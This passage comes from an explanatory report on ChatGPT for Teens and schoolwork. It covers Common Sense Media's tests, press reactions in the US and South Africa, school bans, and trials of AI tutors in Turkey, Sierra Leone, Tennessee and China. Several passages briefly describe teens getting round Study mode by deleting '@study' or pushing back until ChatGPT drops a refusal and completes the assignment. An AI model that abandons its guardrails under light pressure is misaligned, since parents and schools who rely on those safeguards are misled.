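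A single trial shows very little about how often this happens. If ChatGPT completes a reporter's one request, the usual statistical standard rules out only completion rates below 5%, because at a rate of 5% it would still complete one request in 20. Likewise, its one reply to Yeager without a study guide rules out only completion rates above 95%. Two people could send ChatGPT the same request and accurately report opposite results, and the true rate could be almost anything in between.

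Repeated attempts make it even harder to infer how often ChatGPT will produce an essay on request. If each request had an independent one-in-five chance of success, a student who asked once would get the essay 20% of the time, while a student willing to ask five times would get it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A reporter who keeps trying until the guardrail fails is measuring something closer to the second figure. That is reasonable, since plenty of students will ask more than once, but it doesn't show how often a first request succeeds.

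Readers also see only the trials that someone chose to publish. If 20 reporters each made one request and ChatGPT did the homework 10% of the time, the chance that at least one got a finished assignment would be 88% (1 − 0.9^20). That reporter would have a better story to publish than the others. Weldon's article shows that favorable accounts were published too, but nobody knows how many uneventful trials went unreported.

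Common Sense Media's repeated runs largely settle the question of attached worksheets. The individual trials are more useful for covering what the institute did not test. Nelken-Zitser showed that ChatGPT can drop a refusal within a few messages, and Annie noticed a problem that appears only after a long session with the same tutor.

Parents can test this themselves by using their child's account to give ChatGPT one of the child's real assignments. If ChatGPT does the work, they know it will do that kind of assignment. If it refuses, it's better to push back two or three times before drawing a conclusion, since ChatGPT dropped its *Crucible* refusal under very little pressure.

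## Reactions in the education press and in South Africa's exam season

Journalists covering the October assessment mostly led with the failed safety alerts. Some gave Study mode a sentence, and others left it out. Teachers and parents who relied on this coverage often learned little about homework and could easily mistake the overall rating for a judgment about schoolwork.

### Safety first in the education press

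Education Week, a US news outlet for school staff, published Klein's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) on 7 October, the day the assessment came out. According to the subheading, the chatbot was unsafe because it had failed to tell parents promptly about unsafe conversations. Neither the headline nor the subheading mentions homework.

That order is reasonable, because a missed alert about suicide can lead to a death, which is far more serious than a copied worksheet. The alerts were also newer to these readers, because Langreo had told them in 2025 that students could switch Study mode off. OpenAI also built its parental controls with emergencies in mind. Education Week (2025) reported that the company committed to the controls after the suicide of a 16-year-old in California, whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking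 help.

Still, teachers may well read "unsafe for students" as a judgment on ChatGPT as a study tool. "Unsafe for teenagers" would have been closer to the finding.

Two days later MindShift, the education site of the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, republished NPR's report under "Digital Tools". The article covers role-play, friend-like language, crisis responses and parental notifications. It doesn't mention Study mode, Study Hours or the homework tests, and its only reference to learning is OpenAI's stated aim of making ChatGPT a better learning tool for teens. A teacher who reads it could assume that the study features were among the safeguards that failed, which is more or less right, though nothing in the article supports it.

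Study mode was in the news again on 5 November, in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), which featured Tom Siegel of the Youth AI Safety Institute. The program's summary describes parental controls and Study mode as easy to bypass. "Bypass" fits Study Hours and Quiet Hours, which a student can get around on purpose. It fits the alerts less well, since they can fail because ChatGPT never sends one when a teen is in crisis.

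### "Only if you want to study"

Pedro De Bruyckere, who writes a blog on educational research, gave schoolwork much more space. In *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (2026), he began with Study mode and concluded in a subheading that it works, "but only if you want to study". He found it ironic that OpenAI had built a shortcut into a feature meant to keep students from taking shortcuts.

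He also reported how often ChatGPT completed a whole assignment while Study mode was on. The rate fell from 70% before the launch to 18% after it on the 13-year-old's account, but rose from 0% to 88% on the 17-year-old's.

The fall to 18% is OpenAI's best homework result in the assessment, and it deserved more attention than it got. If each rate comes from 40 assignments, ChatGPT completed 7 for the younger student, down from 28, but 35 for the older student, up from none. Across both accounts, the total rose from 28 of 80 (35%) to 42 of 80 (about 53%).

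De Bruyckere blamed the "Show me the answer" button, and the older student's results fit that explanation well. The button appeared in 90% of that account's responses, or about 36 of 40, and ChatGPT completed 35 assignments. On the younger student's account, the button appeared about 17 times, but ChatGPT completed only 7 assignments. Either the testers did not always click it or ChatGPT did not always comply.

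If the button arrived with the teen features, it cannot explain the figures from before the launch. In July and August, two accounts with Study mode on already differed by 70 percentage points, with the younger student getting the finished work. Something about the accounts, or about how the testers turned Study mode on, must have made a large difference. One account of each kind is too few to conclude that the August features improved Study mode for 13-year-olds and worsened it for 17-year-olds.

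After describing the homework shortcuts, De Bruyckere told readers that these were not why Common Sense Media's verdict was so negative, and turned to the alerts and crisis referrals. He also explained that "Unacceptable Risk" is a category in the organization's own framework, not an established scientific measure, and that the assessment was a product review, not a peer-reviewed experiment. His post would have been more useful than the headlines to a school leader deciding what to tell parents.

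### South Africa's final exams

The findings came out while South African students were sitting the matric exams, which are taken at the end of grade 12 and lead to the National Senior Certificate, the country's main school-leaving qualification. A record 962,832 candidates began the exams in October 2026, according to *From AI tutors to maths clubs, learners find new routes* (Pongweni, 2026).

Two South African technology sites connected the American rating to the exams. In *Overhaul needed as risky AI meets SA's curriculum*, published on IT-Online on 21 October, Gibson (2026) relied on Common Sense Media's press release and reported no test of her own. In her only sentence on Study mode, she described it as a way to stop the chatbot from doing children's homework and said it was easy to bypass. She did not explain how to bypass it or tell parents that Study Hours is off until someone schedules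 it.

The only person Gibson quoted was Leora Hessen, founder of HelloAida.ai, a multilingual AI tutoring platform that would presumably gain from parents' doubts about ChatGPT. Hessen argued that the choice is between a platform built for the South African curriculum and one trained on the public web, rather than between AI and no AI. She said general chatbots lack information on the order in which South African schools teach a subject and on how examiners test a concept in November. She wanted AI that helps students understand how to reach an answer, with the teacher still at the center.

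Hessen may be right about the curriculum, though the article offers no evidence, and a student can partly make up for ChatGPT's weaker coverage by pasting a past exam paper into the chat. But even an AI tutor with perfect coverage of the South African syllabus could still write out a student's answers, and perhaps write better ones. To show that HelloAida.ai avoids this problem, someone would have to attach a worksheet, ask for it to be done, and push back after a refusal, as testers did with ChatGPT.

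The next day, iAfrica.com published Whitehead (2026), *ChatGPT For Teens Rated With ‘Unacceptable Risk’ For Teens*, whose full headline adds that thousands of South African students were preparing for final exams. Its opening description of Common Sense Media matches Gibson's word for word, so both writers may have worked from one press release. Both articles rest on the same American tests, so they are not independent signs of South African concern about the product.

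The main result from California probably holds in South Africa too, since a Pythagorean worksheet is much the same in Durban as in Oakland. Assignments in isiZulu or Afrikaans might give a different result, which a local reporter with a teen account could have checked in an afternoon.

The exam headline is also misleading because many matric candidates were already too old for ChatGPT for Teens by exam season, since South African students usually turn 18 during grade 12. They would have been using the ordinary version, which does not have the teen safeguards. The warning applies better to younger students, whose year-end exams Gibson also mentioned.

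Both articles linked the rating to exams, although homework had little influence on it. Hessen went further, describing an "unacceptable risk" to learning as well as safety, though the study features had counted mainly toward a milder "High" score.

Other South African coverage that month treated AI as an ordinary part of studying. Pongweni, writing in the Daily Maverick a week before Gibson, presented digital tools, including AI tutors, as extra academic support alongside community programs. *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on an Oxford University Press survey of school students in four countries, in which South Africa had the widest device gap. For students without a reliable device, that gap is a more pressing problem than how easily "@study" can be deleted.

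Shortcuts also benefit students differently in exam preparation than in homework. Students can get a mark for a finished worksheet without understanding it, but they get no marks for practice questions. A finished answer to a practice question may still help a student who has already tried it and wants to see where the attempt went wrong.

### Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT

Common Sense Media takes the strictest position. The Youth AI Safety Institute asked OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT for now and to pause its marketing of the product. In advice to families, Siegel told NPR, "we're recommending that teens don't use it". Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the tests, told NPR that AI "is not ready for children yet".

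Their case rests on crisis alerts and on a chatbot that talks like a friend. Those are serious reasons, and a parent could accept them without caring about homework. The case is weaker for someone worried only about copied assignments, because a teen who leaves ChatGPT can take the worksheet to another chatbot. De Bruyckere cited Common Sense Media figures showing that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots and that 40% named ChatGPT. Whether the 40% refers to all the children or only to chatbot users, many chatbot users were using something else.

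The two largest US school districts had already imposed their own limits. On 2 September, New York City's mayor and schools chancellor announced a moratorium on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the system's enrollment (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). Los Angeles restricted AI tools for all its students while it reviews its policies. Both measures cover the 2026–27 school year.

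Common Sense Media published the homework tests a month later, so neither district was reacting to them. Merod (2026) reports in *A summer of AI bans in schools* that the push came from grassroots groups of parents, teachers and community members. She described public concerns about student data, well-being and whether AI improves learning. Some education technology experts feared that other districts would follow. Experts had told senators in June that districts lacked the federal resources to introduce AI with proper guardrails and teacher training.

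A district would struggle to enforce such a ban even in its own buildings. Turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and perhaps impossible, according to Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). One reason is that companies keep adding AI to software that schools already use. Google plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI, as Jiang reported in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (2026).

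That switch would do little about the shortcuts in ChatGPT for Teens, because a school's settings for Google's software do not apply to the personal accounts students use, often at home and on their own phones. New York's moratorium also excludes high schools, which most students old enough for the teen version attend. A school ban can protect classwork but does little about homework.

### Using it with an adult involved

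The security company Malwarebytes reacted more mildly when OpenAI launched the teen version. In its *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, Mark Beare, who heads its consumer business, called the launch a step in the right direction. He thought the controls could help if parents link the accounts and set everything up properly, but warned that children of this age are good with technology.

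The October tests showed that his conditions were too lenient for homework, because teenagers could get around Study mode by deleting "@study", even on a linked account with Study Hours on. If a parent sets the schedule and then leaves the room, Study Hours is mostly a reminder.

Parents can do more than change settings, though. A parent who asks a teen to explain the third step of a solution will usually find out whether the teen did the work, without reading the chat or understanding the software. This takes time and some knowledge of the subject. Parents in the families that Yeager, the Oklahoma principal, thought the product might help are short of one or the other, so advice to use ChatGPT with an adult nearby is least effective for the teens who could benefit most from a free tutor.

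### Changing the assignment

Yeager expected students who want a shortcut to find one in some program. On that view, homework that a chatbot can finish in a minute was already a poor test of what a student knows, and a better button in ChatGPT would not make it a better test.

De Bruyckere's subheading supports the same conclusion. If Study mode works only for students who want to study, much depends on why a student is doing the assignment, and teachers influence that more than OpenAI does. Annie, the Alabama student who practiced Spanish in Study mode, told Weldon she found ChatGPT most useful for learning the basics of a subject. She said students should then reach their own conclusions instead of relying on it to do all their thinking.

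A teacher might have students write the first draft in class, ask two or three of them to explain their homework aloud, or count homework for less and a short supervised quiz for more. Each of these takes lesson time, and teachers have little to spare. Hessen mentioned their growing workloads to Gibson. Supervised work can also show that a student hasn't practiced, but it doesn't provide the practice that students still need in subjects like algebra or a foreign language, often at home.

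This position can excuse OpenAI too easily. The company advertised features that guide students through their work, and it could remove "Show me the answer" from Study mode without any teacher redesigning a lesson. But unlike bans and parental controls, changing a homework assignment still works when a student uses a different chatbot, a false age or an older sibling's account.

South Africa's matric candidates have to answer the exam questions without ChatGPT, but the exam comes at the end of the school year. A student who has copied homework since January needs a teacher to notice in March, when there is still time to learn the material.

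## What trials show about ready answers and guided help

A student who copies the answers to a worksheet usually still gets the marks. If copying harms learning, the harm appears later, when the student has to solve similar problems alone, so researchers test students without AI. The trials described here tested other AI tools, not ChatGPT for Teens, which was less than four months old at the start of December 2026. The results differ a good deal.

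### How a finished answer can get in the way

Retrieval practice, which means deliberately recalling something from memory, makes it easier to recall again. Self-explanation, in which students explain to themselves why a step works, connects the step to what they already know and often exposes a misunderstanding. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited research showing that both can improve comprehension and long-term retention more than passive review, and said Study mode's design was consistent with that research.

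Suppose a worksheet problem is to find the third side of a right triangle whose longest side is 10 and one of whose other sides is 6. The student has to remember the Pythagorean theorem, recognize which side is the longest, subtract 36 from 100, and take the square root to get 8. A student who adds by mistake gets about 11.7, and may notice that this is longer than the longest side. A student who attaches the worksheet to a chat and copies down "8" does none of this work.

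Finished solutions can still teach a student who has already tried the problem, and a beginner may learn more from a worked example than from starting a problem without help. How much students learn depends largely on whether they attempt or explain anything themselves, so researchers can't tell whether a chatbot helps them learn by counting how often it gives answers.

### Standard deviations

Researchers often report learning effects in standard deviations, because points on a Turkish algebra exam and a Tennessee screening test are not comparable. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within one standard deviation of the average.

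On an exam with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about 4 points. That gain would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, while a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would drop the same student to about the 42nd.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites earlier research showing that human tutoring programs raise achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, while math practice software usually raises it by 0.05 to 0.20.

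An effect's size in standard deviations depends on whose scores a researcher uses to measure the spread. Oreopoulos and Low's main result is 0.050 standard deviations if they use the control group and 0.040 if they use all students in the schools. Small differences between trials therefore mean little.

### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which compared an ordinary chatbot with one restricted to hints. The experiment took place in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

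About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. The teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right however they could.

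The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. The other two also had laptops with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One of these groups used "GPT Base", which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other used "GPT Tutor", which gave guided help.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the instructions given to both chatbots. GPT Base was told to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer typically got it. GPT Tutor was told to ask for the student's work first, to start by giving as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

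| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The AI groups' scores here are the control group's averages plus the effects Bastani and colleagues estimated. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. But on the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The loss was about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error running from about 3% to 30% of the control group's score.

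Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as the control group, who had practiced with a textbook. That was a better result than GPT Base's, but the GPT Tutor students had scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice and still learned no more. The experiment is therefore evidence that guided help can avoid the harm of ready answers, but not that it teaches more than ordinary practice.

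Bastani and colleagues considered whether the loss arose because GPT Base might have misled students with wrong answers or because students might have copied its answers without thinking. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. When it made reasoning errors on a problem, students did worse on that problem in practice, but there was no sign that they did worse on the matching exam problem. They seem to have copied the answers without absorbing the reasoning, whether it was right or wrong.

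The chat logs are consistent with these results. Students most often simply asked GPT Base for the answer, and Edutopia reported that such requests made up a third of their interactions. Over the four sessions, students with GPT Tutor asked for help and tried out their own answers more.

Students were poor judges of how the tools affected their learning. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users overestimated their exam performance. A teenager who says that ChatGPT's answers help with algebra may sincerely believe it, even if the answers don't help.

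GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Students who read the answers would have more accurate work to learn from, but copying would teach them no more than before, and students might check the answers even less. The model's age matters more for GPT Tutor, because a newer model might teach better.

Only GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and notes, so some of its advantage may have come from accuracy rather than from its reluctance to give answers. Study mode has no such notes for a worksheet that a student attaches. Students also took each exam right after practicing, so the experiment offers little evidence of what they remembered a month later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026) that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions and that much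 more work was needed on long-term learning.

Other students have learned more with AI than without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who were not allowed to use AI in a learning session raised their test scores from 30.6% to 56.3%. Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than that and were still ahead a week later. Students have less reason to copy in a session meant for learning than on practice problems that count toward a grade, which may partly explain why the results differed from those in Turkey.

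### Eight weeks in Sierra Leone

Guided help had a better result in Sierra Leone than in the trial in Turkey. Google DeepMind ran the Sierra Leone trial with Fab AI, and their report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covers 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that coaches students through problems much as Study mode does. The others continued with their regular lessons.

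Google asked teachers to use the tool in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The average student used it for 15 hours, according to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*.

Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Guided Learning classrooms. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or larger than the gain from most human tutoring.

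Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain over eight weeks as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, and implies that students there usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The same gain would represent less time in a school system where students normally learn faster.

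Google also reported that students sought understanding, rather than just answers, in more than 90% of their conversations. This contrasts sharply with Turkey, where students also worked in class but had GPT Base. However, Guided Learning was meant to coach students, and a teacher had built the lesson around it. A student working alone at home the night before an essay is due might use the feature quite differently.

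Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterward. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the group with complete results. About a fifth of enrolled students are missing from that group. The trial compared Guided Learning with ordinary lessons, so it cannot show whether Guided Learning worked better than a chatbot that simply answers, or whether another new computer activity would have worked as well.

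### One click away in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested what happens when a school offers a tutor and lets students decide how much to use it. Their trial covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website for lessons and practice, with its AI tutor Khanmigo.

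The students were below grade level in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. They could open Khanmigo with one click from the exercise page, and it gave hints and questions but not answers. Students in the other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

The gains were small, at about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and 0.08 in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimated a gain of 0.14 for students who stayed in the remedial sessions throughout the second year. Each hour of practice produced about as much improvement as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

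Khanmigo could hardly have added much, because students rarely used it. In the second year, 96% of students messaged it at least once, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and some students typed "idk", asked for the answer or requested a joke.

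On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default shortly after the exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. This finding is directly relevant to Study Hours, which also relies on a default.

The trial tested practice and the tutor together, so it cannot isolate Khanmigo's contribution. Many students in the comparison grades also used good software, which would make the program look less effective than it would against worksheets alone. Oreopoulos and Low were still waiting for the state test results, which will show whether the gains extend beyond the district's own assessment.

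Like Khanmigo, another AI tutoring program got little use. LA School Report described a Stanford study in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". His remark suggests that Annie, the Alabama student who enjoyed practicing Spanish in Study mode, was an exception.

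### University trials

University students have gained from AI too, even on exams taken without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed uses of AI for their own courses. The researchers measured learning with assessments that students could not complete with AI, usually supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59.

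A smaller trial, in a course on mathematical proofs, shows how homework scores can mislead a teacher about such gains. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports that some of the 153 students were randomly given earlier access to an AI support system, which raised their homework scores by 2.56 points. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the other students 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

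### The 26,811 Chinese students

The most alarming figures come from China, in a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. Many people have seen these figures secondhand. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that an AI model compiles and a statistician reviews, summarized them in July from a news report and asked readers to look for the original.

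One study followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished the work in 30% less time. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on high school entrance exams and by 24% on college entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares students who took up AI on their own, without being assigned to use it, with students who had not. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group's scores changed rather than the scores themselves. If adopters' average score fell from 70 to 60 while other students' fell from 70 to 68, the estimated effect of AI would be 8 of the 10 lost points.

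This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one always having been better at mathematics. It works only if the adopters' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way as everyone else's. A student who is losing interest in school, or who doesn't understand a new topic, may turn to AI for that reason. The student's marks would have dropped anyway, but the method would count the drop as an effect of the chatbot.

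The timing gives the researchers' conclusion some support. According to The Decoder, AI use in the county jumped when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models in September 2024 and January 2025, and few teenagers would have happened to lose their motivation on those dates. But students still chose whether to try the new models, and they reported their own use. By the end, about 80% said they used AI, which left a small and possibly unusual group for comparison.

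Columbia University's newsletter adds that about 80% of the learning losses were tied to students who finished homework quickly and scored highly on it. Students who copied answers would show this pattern, but so might students who had stopped caring about school, because they would also want to finish quickly.

The size of the loss in the Chinese study is another reason for caution. In Turkey, students scored 17% lower on an exam about the problems they had just practiced with a chatbot. The Chinese exams covered everything students had learned in up to nine subjects, including in class, so a 20% fall would mean that homework accounts for a great deal of learning. The study is good evidence that homework and exam scores diverged as students took up AI. It makes a causal effect plausible but cannot establish one as a randomized trial could.

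### OpenAI's evidence for Study mode

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it said its own early evaluation of tools like Study mode had shown "promising gains in student performance". It had described that evaluation five months earlier in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026).

More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The researchers gave some of them one of two versions of Study mode, while the others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI-generated summaries. Study sessions were meant to last 40 minutes, and the analysis included everyone offered Study mode, regardless of how much they used it.

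In microeconomics, students with Study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, which would mean an average of 69 if the control group had averaged 60. In neuroscience, their scores were slightly higher, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from chance. It said that onboarding and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. The analysis was unfinished when OpenAI published these results in March.

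"Promising" is a fair description of the microeconomics result, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention that only one of the two subjects showed a clear gain, or that the participants were college students. These results are weak evidence for a product aimed at 13-year-olds.

A bigger limitation is that OpenAI's trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. It therefore doesn't show whether a teenager learns more in Study mode than by getting answers from the ordinary version, which is what parents want to know. Its results could mean that guided help works well, or that any chatbot works better than 40 minutes of searching the web for economics videos.

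OpenAI concluded that exam scores alone were too narrow a measure and began building its own tools to track qualities such as persistence and motivation. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a blog post from Durham University, was openly cynical about a company inventing a new measure after mixed results. The suspicion is understandable, but OpenAI is right that a short trial can miss slow effects, which the Chinese study suggests could be serious. The new measures would be more convincing if they supplemented ordinary exams rather than replaced them.

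OpenAI has since reported another experiment, with researchers at Bocconi University in Italy and more than 1,000 students, in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). According to the report, access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of students' work on an assignment. GPT Base also improved students' work in Turkey while they had access to it, but better work with ChatGPT doesn't show what students can do without it.

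### Working when used, and getting used

The trials are easier to reconcile if we ask separately whether guided help works for students who use it and whether students use it when they could do something easier.

There is reasonable evidence that AI tutoring can work. Students in Sierra Leone gained from it, and newer models may tutor about as well as people do in some subjects. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, a US exam for admission to graduate school. Students gained equally from AI and human tutors, counting differences of up to about 4 percentage points as equivalent. However, these students were practicing for an exam rather than doing homework they had to hand in.

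The evidence on whether students choose guided help is less encouraging. In Turkey, students with GPT Tutor could not switch to another website because a teacher and a staff member were watching. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the lesson. The Tennessee students had to attend their sessions but did not have to use Khanmigo, a tutor that would not give them the answer. They mostly ignored it, even though they had no other chatbot in the sessions that would.

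A teenager who wants to finish quickly has a better alternative to guided help in ChatGPT for Teens than any of the Tennessee students had, because "Show me the answer" can appear inside Study mode itself.

A rough calculation shows why both questions matter. Suppose a student gains 0.26 standard deviations from always using guided help, as in Sierra Leone, and loses 0.2 from always taking answers, as with GPT Base in Turkey. If the effects add up in proportion to use, the student has to choose guided help about 43% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. If guided help only matches a textbook, as GPT Tutor did, any use of ready answers leaves the student worse off overall. The figures come from different countries and tests, so the 43% is only an illustration.

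Schools and software companies can influence the choice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied software that required students to get three answers in a row correct. That requirement alone did not improve results on a later test. Results were most encouraging when the researchers combined it with an AI tutor, although the gains were only marginally significant. They concluded that the value of AI tutoring depends on a structure that makes students learn from their mistakes.

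OpenAI could run a similar trial of Study mode. It could remove "Show me the answer" for a randomly chosen half of a group of consenting teenagers, then give the whole group a paper test a month later. It already has a suitable partner in Estonia, where it is trying out its new measures with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18.
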